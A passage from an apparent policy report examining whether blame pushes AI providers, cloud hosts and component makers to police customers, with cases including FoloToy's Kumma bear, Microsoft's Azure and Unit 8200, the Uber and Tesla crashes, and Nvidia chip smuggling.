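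Companies' filings suggest that most AI incidents matter little to investors. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these disclosures with AI incidents, and counts a company as involved if it provided or deployed the system. Companies revised their disclosures to refer to a specific incident in only about 1 percent of cases, and reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents themselves.

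Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of incidents in which a system failed or was insecure, but for only 2 percent of incidents that harmed society more broadly, for example by damaging public information. Lawyers may leave an incident out for reasons unrelated to investors' concerns, such as avoiding an admission of fault. But if the filings reflect what investors care about, blame gives companies much less reason to prevent harms that no particular person can sue over.

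Unlike an event study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) examined whether shares that tend to move with a certain kind of AI news earn higher average returns, which would mean that investors demand extra compensation for holding them.

Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025, used software to sort them into topics, and built daily measures of four kinds of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only the misinformation measure was reliably linked to stock returns. After standard adjustments, the shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than the least sensitive, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year.

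The measure peaked on news about government policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen interprets the finding as investors wanting compensation for uncertainty about AI policy. It does not mean that they fear being blamed for chatbots' wrong answers. The articles produced no usable measure of system failures, the category closest to Hearthline's fire, so Shen could not test whether investors demand compensation for that risk.

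Even a clear finding of no extra return would not have shown that failures are harmless to the firms involved. If a chatbot scandal cuts one company's value by 5 percent, an investor with equal amounts in 100 companies loses only 0.05 percent and has little reason to demand a higher return for that risk.

Blame that spread across the whole AI industry would lower many companies' share prices at once, so investors could not escape it by spreading their money among those companies. A test like Shen's could in principle detect such blame, if newspapers reported enough failures to build a measure from them.

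The hardest problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in early 2026. Investors revalue a private company when it raises money, which may be months after an incident and after much other news. Relying on listed companies also leaves out many incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* collected 9,001 incidents but could match only 1,901 of them with American securities filings from before and after the incident.

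Researchers could look at a private provider's listed shareholders instead, but the effect would be very diluted. Suppose a technology company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a private provider worth $800 billion. An incident that cuts the provider's value by 3 percent costs the shareholder $6 billion, or 0.2 percent of its own value. If the shareholder's daily stock return typically differs from the expected return by 1.5 percentage points, researchers would need about 225 similar incidents to distinguish an average loss of that size from chance. Few providers will have so many serious, clearly dated incidents.

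Subsidiaries cause the same difficulty. Wang and Laufer write that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox fell after the Cruise accident, but Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon, and neither has separately listed shares. Robotaxis are a small part of each parent company's business.

Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, so an ordinary event study of a large model provider may soon be possible. In the meantime, daily usage may be a better measure than share prices. Researchers could use data from a service such as OpenRouter to check whether a provider loses traffic in the days after a customer's product failure makes the news. They could also check whether the lost traffic moves to rival providers or disappears, which would help to separate blame for one provider from distrust of all providers.

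## How model providers have treated customers whose products caused harm

A model provider's treatment of careless customers is more direct evidence of whether the prospect of blame affects its behaviour than surveys and share prices, which suggest how much blame might harm it. The case of a teddy bear is the best documented because the same consumer group tested the toy before and after its maker lost access to an AI model.

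### The teddy bear that lost its model

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear made by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. It has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection, and in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o generated its replies.

U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), its researchers tested four toys with chatbots, and a bear called Kumma did worst. It explained how to light a match and where to find knives, pills and plastic bags. When the researchers raised a sexual topic, the bear described it in detail and then introduced new sexual topics. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour.

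OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and did not disclose the terms. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies and that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer. FoloToy first planned to withdraw only its Kumma teddy bear, but it stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.

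The halt lasted two weeks at most. By 27 November Kumma was on sale again at the same price, and FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance (AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). When PIRG retested the bear in December, it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual fetishes. In PIRG's November 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

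It is unclear which model the bear uses now. In March 2026 FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored the company's access. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI has released. If it opened a new account, the suspension did not even keep FoloToy off OpenAI's models.

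### Whether the suspension made toys safer

Kumma improved, but OpenAI could not have improved it directly, because the bear came back on another company's model. The suspension, the bad press and the lost sales may each have frightened FoloToy into being careful, and the change of model could have helped by itself. Two other toys that PIRG tested more than once provide a rough comparison.

| Toy | What followed the earlier tests | PIRG's tests in November 2026 |
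|---|---|---|
| Kumma | OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which halted sales | Cut off inappropriate conversations |
| Alilo's Smart AI Bunny | Alilo promised a detailed review | Gave sexually explicit answers again, and said where to find knives and bleach |
| Miko 3 | No reported suspension | Protested less when researchers ended a conversation |

The comparison suggests that losing a provider may help, since the toymaker that lost one fixed its product and Alilo did not. But Miko also improved, apparently without pressure from a provider, and its earlier faults were milder than Kumma's. Three toys are too few to separate the effect of losing a provider from other causes. The tests measure what a toy will tell an adult researcher who tries to provoke it, so they show how dangerous the toy could be, not how many children it has harmed.

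Alilo had advertised its bunny as using GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. If that was true, a second toymaker using OpenAI's technology failed PIRG's tests two years in a row. Press coverage of the failures does not mention OpenAI suspending Alilo.

Punishment that depends on a consumer group's tests is also a weak deterrent. Campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026, and PIRG tested seven toys that year. If PIRG chose at random from 50 toys, a careless toymaker would have about a 14 percent chance of exposure. A two-week halt costs about 4 percent of a year's sales, so the expected loss is roughly half a percent of a year's sales. That estimate is probably too low, since a halt just before Christmas would cost more and bad publicity can outlast a halt. Even if the true loss were five times as large, many toymakers might prefer to take the risk.

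### What five providers asked a toymaker

PIRG next looked at what providers do before anything goes wrong. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, it applied for developer access and then tried to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG applied under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." The table combines Landymore's account with NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewrite of an NBC article.

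| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Asked whether the product was for minors | PIRG built the teddy-bear chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | No | Not reported |
| xAI | 13 | No | Not reported |

The four companies that did not ask required little more than an email address and a credit card number. PIRG built the chatbot on three platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

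Anthropic did better, but PIRG still built the bear despite the company's question. Anthropic allows products for children if the developer adds suitable safeguards, so it might not refuse a developer who answered honestly. Developers who registered as individuals instead of organisations also never saw its extra rules for such products, so a toymaker who selected the wrong option could miss them.

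Google had the strictest written policy, which bans developers from using its models in products aimed at people under 18. PIRG nevertheless found five toys whose sellers claimed they ran on Google's Gemini, and more than 20 whose sellers claimed they used OpenAI's models. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so the true numbers may be lower. Outsiders can't tell which model a toy uses, and PIRG's R.J. Cross argued that people should be able to find out.

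PIRG tested only the sign-up process. A provider could accept every customer and rely on monitoring to find the careless ones, and OpenAI told PIRG that it protects minors with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious text. Classifiers would find little to flag in a prototype that no child has used. But Kumma was already on the market in 2025, and OpenAI announced its suspension only after PIRG had published, so either the monitoring had missed the bear or OpenAI had not acted on what it found.

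OpenAI removed one toymaker within a day of bad publicity, but four months later it still was not asking new developers whether they were making toys. It may have expected dishonest developers to lie, or not wanted to put off honest ones. Cost can't explain the omission, because adding a line to a form is cheaper than the $50 automated check that was worth running in the earlier example.

OpenAI may also have preferred not to know which customers were making products for children. Cross said that in a provider's position she would at least want a list of everyone who planned to make one. Such a list would help a provider watch those customers more closely, but after an accident it would also prove that the provider had known a toy was using its model. OpenAI had already said that toymakers were responsible for keeping minors away from unsuitable content, which is the kind of position the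 distancing view predicts. But its sign-up form would look the same if the company had simply never thought much about toys.

### Where campaigners aimed their demands

PIRG blamed the AI companies by name, but most of the formal demands went to the companies that make and sell the toys. In December 2025 two US senators wrote to the chief executives of six toymakers, including FoloToy, Miko and Mattel, according to Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group. In November 2026 more than 155 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay.

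Retailers were the firms that acted when a plush cat called Pixie-Paw, sold for children as young as three, produced violent content. NBC News bought one and found that it would describe massacres and gang rape. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the toy after NBC contacted them. Its maker, Contixo, says that it runs on ChatGPT, which connected OpenAI to the case, but the exact model is unknown, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет*.

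Amazon went further, removing toys from at least eight brands and saying that sellers of AI toys now needed approval in advance (Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann (2026)) reports that this happened about two weeks after PIRG's new report. A retailer can require approval for any toy, including one that runs on an open-weight model with no provider monitoring it. Amazon has not explained how it will decide which brands to approve.

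Amazon's removals affected both careful and careless toymakers. Amazon removed Alilo's bunny, but it also removed toys from Miko, which says that PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safety guardrails. New laws in California and New York will also ban certain chatbot toys for several years, starting in early 2027. A toymaker that spent money on safety in 2026 may have nothing to sell, like the Chinese dairies that lost exports even though they hadn't contaminated any milk. A provider that had built a child-safe model for toymakers would face the same risk.

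In November 2026 a BBC test found that a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a message meant for people at risk of self-harm. Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that nobody could find out who made the toy. When reporters cannot identify a toy's manufacturer, they have little hope of identifying the firm that trained its model.

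### OpenAI and the sale of Cursor

FoloToy was probably a small account, so OpenAI lost little by closing it. OpenAI had also announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, and Landymore wondered whether OpenAI would be as strict with Mattel. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to give up a large customer, though not because of an accident.

The customer was Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models. SpaceX had just bought it for $60 billion in shares. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026) that it would end the supply contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and would not supply Cursor with its next model, Astra.

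OpenAI said it acted because it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It cited two earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies, both now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how customers used them.

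Commercial rivalry would explain the decision equally well. SpaceX develops the Grok models through xAI, and they compete with OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 together in July. OpenAI therefore withheld its best model, Astra, from a competitor's product.

OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra is consistent with either worry about misuse or jealousy, and the details do little to show which motivated it. OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it had to decide quickly whatever its reason. A provider that feared serious misuse might have wanted to end access at once, but OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, which it said was to help programmers who relied on its models.

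A better test would be a sale to a company with the same record of broken contracts but no AI models of its own. If OpenAI had cancelled that contract too, rivalry would be a poor explanation. Rivalry and concern about broken contracts can also overlap, because a competitor has more reason to break a provider's terms, for instance by training its own models on the answers it gets.

In either case, this is weak evidence that blame leads providers to prevent harm. OpenAI's announcement described broken contracts and did not mention anyone Cursor had harmed. A provider's terms protect both its business and the public, and it can enforce them solely to protect its business. The case does show that OpenAI will give up a major distributor of its models when it has a strong enough reason. The Next Web thought the decision would hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, because Cursor's users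 could already choose Grok 4.5.

### Claude inside a military system

Sometimes a provider cannot find out whether its model contributed to a harm. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using the software company Palantir's Maven system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude.

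Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

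Both of Amodei's statements could be true and still help Anthropic avoid responsibility. Saying that a human decides puts the responsibility on the customer, as does OpenAI's contract, which requires a retailer to check its chatbot's answers. Not knowing what Claude did makes Anthropic harder to blame. But a military customer has good reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic may have had no way to find out.

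Even full records might not have settled the question. If the intelligence was out of date, Claude could have summarised it accurately and still helped to put a school on a list of targets. Hearthline's chatbot makes the same kind of error when it accurately repeats the wrong page of the manual. The firm that connects the model to the data would be best placed to notice such errors, followed by the customer that supplies the data.

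The public evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether stricter supervision by Anthropic would have saved anyone, but it does show that news reports can name a famous provider even when its part in the harm is unknown. A provider that expects such coverage has a reason to demand better access to customers' records before signing a contract, or to refuse customers who won't grant that access.

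### The price of limits on a powerful customer

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had already been insisting on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, just before the war, the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as with the department. Anthropic challenged the move in court.

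This was policing in advance, since Anthropic refused to permit certain uses rather than punishing a customer for an accident. The earlier condition for when policing is financially worthwhile counted only the lost margin on the customer being policed, but a government can also drive away other customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government account has a margin of $50 million a year and a 50 percent chance of leaving if the provider insists on its limits. The expected cost is $25 million. If contractors whose accounts are worth $150 million would leave with the government, the expected cost rises to $100 million. The provider would then need to avoid four times as much blame to justify the same limits.

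Anthropic held to its limits anyway, which suggests that it expected a very large benefit from them or cared about something besides the blame it might receive. The benefit could include its reputation among employees and other customers, and it may also have been acting on its own principles. The dispute therefore offers only modest support for the view that providers police their customers because they fear blame, but it is good evidence that a provider will sometimes police them even when it loses a lot by doing so.

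The limits would probably not have prevented the strike on the school either. If a human made the final decision, as Amodei said, the strike did not involve a fully autonomous weapon, and it had nothing to do with surveillance of Americans. A provider can win an argument over the most alarming uses of its model and still have little influence over its ordinary uses.

### Enforcement that outsiders never see

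These cases give a distorted picture of how providers behave, because outsiders mostly hear about suspensions after a scandal has attracted reporters. A provider has little reason to announce that it rejected a toymaker at sign-up, or blocked one after its own software flagged a conversation, and the toymaker has even less reason to do so.

Suppose a provider suspends 1,000 businesses in a year, 990 because of its own monitoring and ten because of news reports. If the public hears about all ten suspensions caused by news reports but only one of the others, then news reports caused ten of the 11 known suspensions, or 91 percent, but only 1 percent of all suspensions.

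A second distortion makes providers look more responsive to publicity than they are, because reporters cover suspensions but usually don't cover a provider's failure to act. Suppose 20 scandals lead to five suspensions. All five will probably be reported. If reporters return to only three of the other 15 cases, providers will seem to have acted in five cases out of eight, when they acted in five out of 20.

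The toy tests are less prone to the second distortion, because the testers chose the toys without knowing how any provider would react. PIRG and NBC found several toys that gave sexually explicit, violent or dangerous answers, including Kumma, Alilo's bunny, the GoLabs AI Panda and Pixie-Paw. Only Kumma's maker is publicly known to have lost its provider. The sample is tiny, and providers may have dealt with the other makers privately, but the pattern fits the lack of recorded responses to such incidents in the AI Incident Database.

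Better figures would have to come from the providers. A provider would need to count suspended business customers separately, because a total of banned accounts can mix businesses like FoloToy with spammers and fraudsters. It would also need to report how many of those suspensions began with its own monitoring and how many with a complaint or a news story. It could also report how many suspended firms it later found using its models again under another name.

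## How cloud hosts and component makers have responded

Cloud hosts and component makers are further from users than model providers are, and usually know less about what a customer's product does. If distance makes blame easier to avoid, these firms should distance themselves from their customers' conduct more than model providers do, and police it less. Several have faced heavy publicity over what their customers did or over products they did not sell to the public: Microsoft over the Israeli military's use of its cloud, car-industry suppliers over two fatal crashes, and Nvidia over chips smuggled to China.

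### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, storage and AI services such as translation, partly through its cloud platform, Azure. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Employees raised concerns, and in May Microsoft (2025) replied that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

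Microsoft also said its reviews did not cover the ministry's government cloud, which relied on other providers, or customers' use of its software on their own servers, because it could not see either.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, in +972 Magazine, drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked company documents. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services.

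Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

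### What Microsoft could not see, and what it did not look at

Microsoft had no technical means of inspecting another company's cloud, but it controlled the machines that held the recordings on Azure. What kept it from inspecting those recordings was its promise not to read customers' content. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, so the September findings came entirely from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails.

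Some of those records probably existed in May, when the first review found nothing. If so, the Guardian helped mainly by telling Microsoft where to look. Even without reading content, a host can notice that a military customer is storing an enormous amount of data in a particular country and ask the customer why.

Staff closer to the customer may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had fairly clear indications of what the project was for. In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the subsidiary's head was leaving after an investigation into its work with the ministry, amid claims that local managers had not been fully open about it. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. If the claims are right, a large company can truthfully say that its leaders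 did not know something that some of its employees knew.

### Where the recordings went

The suspension may have come too late to affect the recordings. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, sources told the Guardian that the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, seemed to have left the Netherlands within days of the August story. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions about seven weeks after the story. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this.

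The military could also have moved the surveillance to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions it controlled, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent this. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* carries that report, in which an Israeli security official also said the decision had done "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military.

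Globes later reported estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. The two companies won Israel's government cloud contract in 2021, and people in the industry believe its terms let the government collect data more freely and make it hard for the companies to cancel. A customer that expects supervision can therefore look for a host that has given up the power to supervise it by contract. As early as 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

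If the recordings are now on another company's servers, the suspension reduced Microsoft's share of any future blame without protecting the people whose calls the military recorded. It may still deter other Azure customers, or make the next host more careful, but there is no public evidence of either.

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised closer human rights review before signing national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies and more guidance for employees. The review before signing is the most promising, since it could prevent harm that no newspaper has discovered. But Microsoft described no contract that the new process would have stopped. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that nobody examined the stored data and that the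 summary does not mention the departures in Israel. The ministry remains a customer, and protest organisers were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft end the relationship, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### Employees, investors and customers

Employees and former employees put the most visible pressure on Microsoft. In August 2025 police arrested 25 people in eight days, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*, and seven demonstrators barricaded themselves in Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers that week, The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel* reports. But Smith addressed the September announcement to employees and acknowledged how much many of them cared. Microsoft also gave employees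 a new channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they choose, about how customers use its technology.

An engineer interrupted the chief executive's speech at Microsoft's annual conference in May, but protest alone was not enough. By August the company faced both larger protests and detailed evidence, so the timing does not show how much each contributed. The digital-rights group EFF credits journalism and public pressure as well as workers.

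Investors were slower to respond. In July 2025, about 60 shareholders with $80 million in shares, roughly 0.002 percent of the company, filed a proposal asking Microsoft to assess whether its checks on customers worked. It won 26.34 percent of the votes in December, by Microsoft's published count. GeekWire reported that the two big firms that advise shareholders on votes were split on the proposal. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held about $50 billion in Microsoft shares, voted against it (Skjeseth, 2025, *Norway*).

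That vote came more than two months after the suspension, so it could have influenced the decision only if Microsoft anticipated it. In their 2025 briefing, *Risky Business*, the proposal's supporters called Microsoft's measures "largely reactive" and cited the suspension as evidence. Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its filers hold more than $300 million in shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

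There is little sign that other customers pushed Microsoft to act. The only customer known to have moved work elsewhere is the ministry, which did so as Microsoft became stricter. Customers may prefer a host that does not investigate them. A bank that stores its records on Azure would worry if Microsoft started opening files to look for misuse. Smith told employees that privacy had business value because customers must be able to trust the service.

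The revenue at stake was small for Microsoft. In 2023 the company expected its partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total was $500 million, the yearly amount would be about 0.04 percent of Microsoft's $282 billion revenue in its 2025 financial year. European law gave Microsoft a reason to act beyond protecting its reputation, because the data was in the Netherlands. Globes reports that the company feared legal and regulatory trouble there.

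### Five suppliers after the Uber crash

Car suppliers faced similar questions in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors, computers and driving software to a Volvo XC90. Reporters quickly identified the parts' makers, and several explained publicly why their parts were not at fault.

| Supplier | What it made | What it said or did |
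|---|---|---|
| Volvo | The car and its standard safety features | Expressed sympathy, helped investigators and kept working with Uber |
| Aptiv | Radar and camera for Volvo's driver-assistance system | Said Uber had switched that system off, so its technology had not failed |
| Mobileye | Chips and vision software for the same system | Ran its software on the police video and said it detected Herzberg about a second before impact |
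| Velodyne | Lidar, a sensor that maps surroundings with lasers | Said its sensor could detect her but did not decide when to brake |
| Nvidia | Processors | Paused its own road tests, then said Uber did not use its self-driving platform |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) largely confirmed the suppliers' accounts in 2019. Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The board found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety practices had contributed.

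These statements reduced the suppliers' share of the blame, but they also helped direct blame at the firm that could fix the problem. A supplier that truthfully explains why its part did not fail makes the failure easier to trace. Mobileye's demonstration was less useful as evidence, and it also served as an advertisement. Recognising a person on a recording does not prove that a car would have braked. With a second's warning and immediate hard braking, the car might have slowed from 39 miles per hour to about 20, which could have saved Herzberg.

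Volvo had more influence over the car than the makers of its parts did. It ran 20 simulations for the NTSB, in which its standard braking system avoided the collision 17 times and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo and Uber then arranged for that system to stay on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had switched it off partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other, so both companies had to work on the fix. Volvo also had a commercial reason to help, since it had agreed in 2017 to sell Uber up to 24,000 cars over three years. That was about 8,000 a year, a little over 1 percent of the cars Volvo sold in 2018.

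Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8 percent on the day it announced that it was pausing its tests. The Nasdaq index fell about 3 percent that day, and Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so the car crash could explain at most a few percentage points of the drop. Investors may also have worried that self-driving cars would arrive later, which would hurt a chip company even if nobody blamed its chips.

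### Why Mobileye and Tesla parted

Two years earlier Mobileye had gone further and decided to stop supplying a customer. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla Model S, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on, drove under a trailer crossing the highway. When the crash became public, Mobileye, which supplied the camera chip and vision software, said its current technology was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and would not handle crossing vehicles until 2018. In late July it announced that it would not supply Tesla beyond the current generation of chip.

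The companies gave conflicting accounts of why they split. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the split was inevitable because Mobileye had to support hundreds of models from older carmakers and could not move quickly enough. In September Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety" with a system meant only to assist drivers. Tesla replied that Mobileye had learned of its plan to develop its own vision software and had tried to make Tesla stop that work, pay more and commit to Mobileye's future products.

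Mobileye denied this. It said it had warned Musk in 2015 about letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that Musk had assured it Autopilot would require hands on. Both companies could be partly right, since a supplier can dislike how a customer uses its product and also resent the customer's plan to replace it.

The NTSB's 2017 report partly supported Mobileye's safety concern. It found that the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's overreliance on Autopilot had caused the crash, and that Tesla's design had contributed by letting drivers disengage for long periods. But if Mobileye's account is accurate, it kept selling Tesla its chips for months after learning of the danger. It ended the relationship only after a death had made that danger public. Tesla was also a minor customer for Mobileye, which supplied more than 20 other carmakers.

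The danger continued after Mobileye stopped supplying Tesla. Tesla switched to Nvidia processors and its own vision software, and in March 2019 another Florida driver, Jeremy Banner, died when his Tesla drove under a crossing truck on Autopilot. By distancing itself from Tesla, Mobileye avoided blame for that crash. It might have done more for safety in 2015, when Tesla had no replacement ready, by refusing to supply the chip until Tesla required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

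These supply relationships have since changed in ways that may make it harder for companies to distance themselves from crashes. Tesla began using its own driving chips in 2019, which left no outside chipmaker to share the blame. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and now depends on other companies' driving systems. Mobileye and Nvidia have moved from selling parts towards selling sensors, computers and driving software as a package. In October 2025 Nvidia and Uber announced plans for a fleet of up to 100,000 vehicles built on Nvidia's self-driving platform, starting in 2027. If one of those vehicles kills a pedestrian, Nvidia will not be able to say that Uber doesn't use its platform, as it did in 2018.

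### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Nvidia's current problem is where its products end up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

By 3 December 2026, Huang had changed position, telling the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down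 the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

A supply chain that long is a real obstacle. Nvidia's chips usually go into computers that other companies build and sell on, and the buyer may rent them to somebody else. But the senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, which often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months. Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia will not sell to.

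This was policing, but it did not establish where the chips had gone. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and both Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Newsweek reported in December that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

The hearing also raised doubts about how far Congress can rely on a supplier's own checks. Jensen Huang had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). American officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang does not believe. In a House interview two days earlier, he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122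 times, according to the committees' count, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The questioning lasted more than 11 hours, so some of those answers are unsurprising from anyone who runs a large company, but they would also help an executive whose liability depended on what the company knew.

### Why smuggling is a hard case for the supplier

Smuggling increases Nvidia's sales, because smugglers pay for the chips, whereas a gas heater fire or a car recall reduces a supplier's sales. Demand contagion therefore gives Nvidia no reason to intervene, and only blame or the law can give it one.

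Fines might not be enough to deter sales to smugglers. As a hypothetical example, suppose smugglers buy $1 billion of chips and Nvidia makes a $700 million profit on them. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an unlawful sale, or $2 billion in this case. If Nvidia had a 10 percent chance of being fined that amount, the expected cost would be $200 million, far below the profit. The chance would have to exceed 35 percent to make the sale unprofitable on average. A company that sold lawfully to a customer that seemed honest might owe nothing.

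But when chips are scarce, Nvidia loses very little by refusing a suspicious buyer, because another customer will buy the chips. The lost margin M in the earlier condition for policing is then close to zero. Nvidia has more reason to overlook warning signs when its chips are not sold out.

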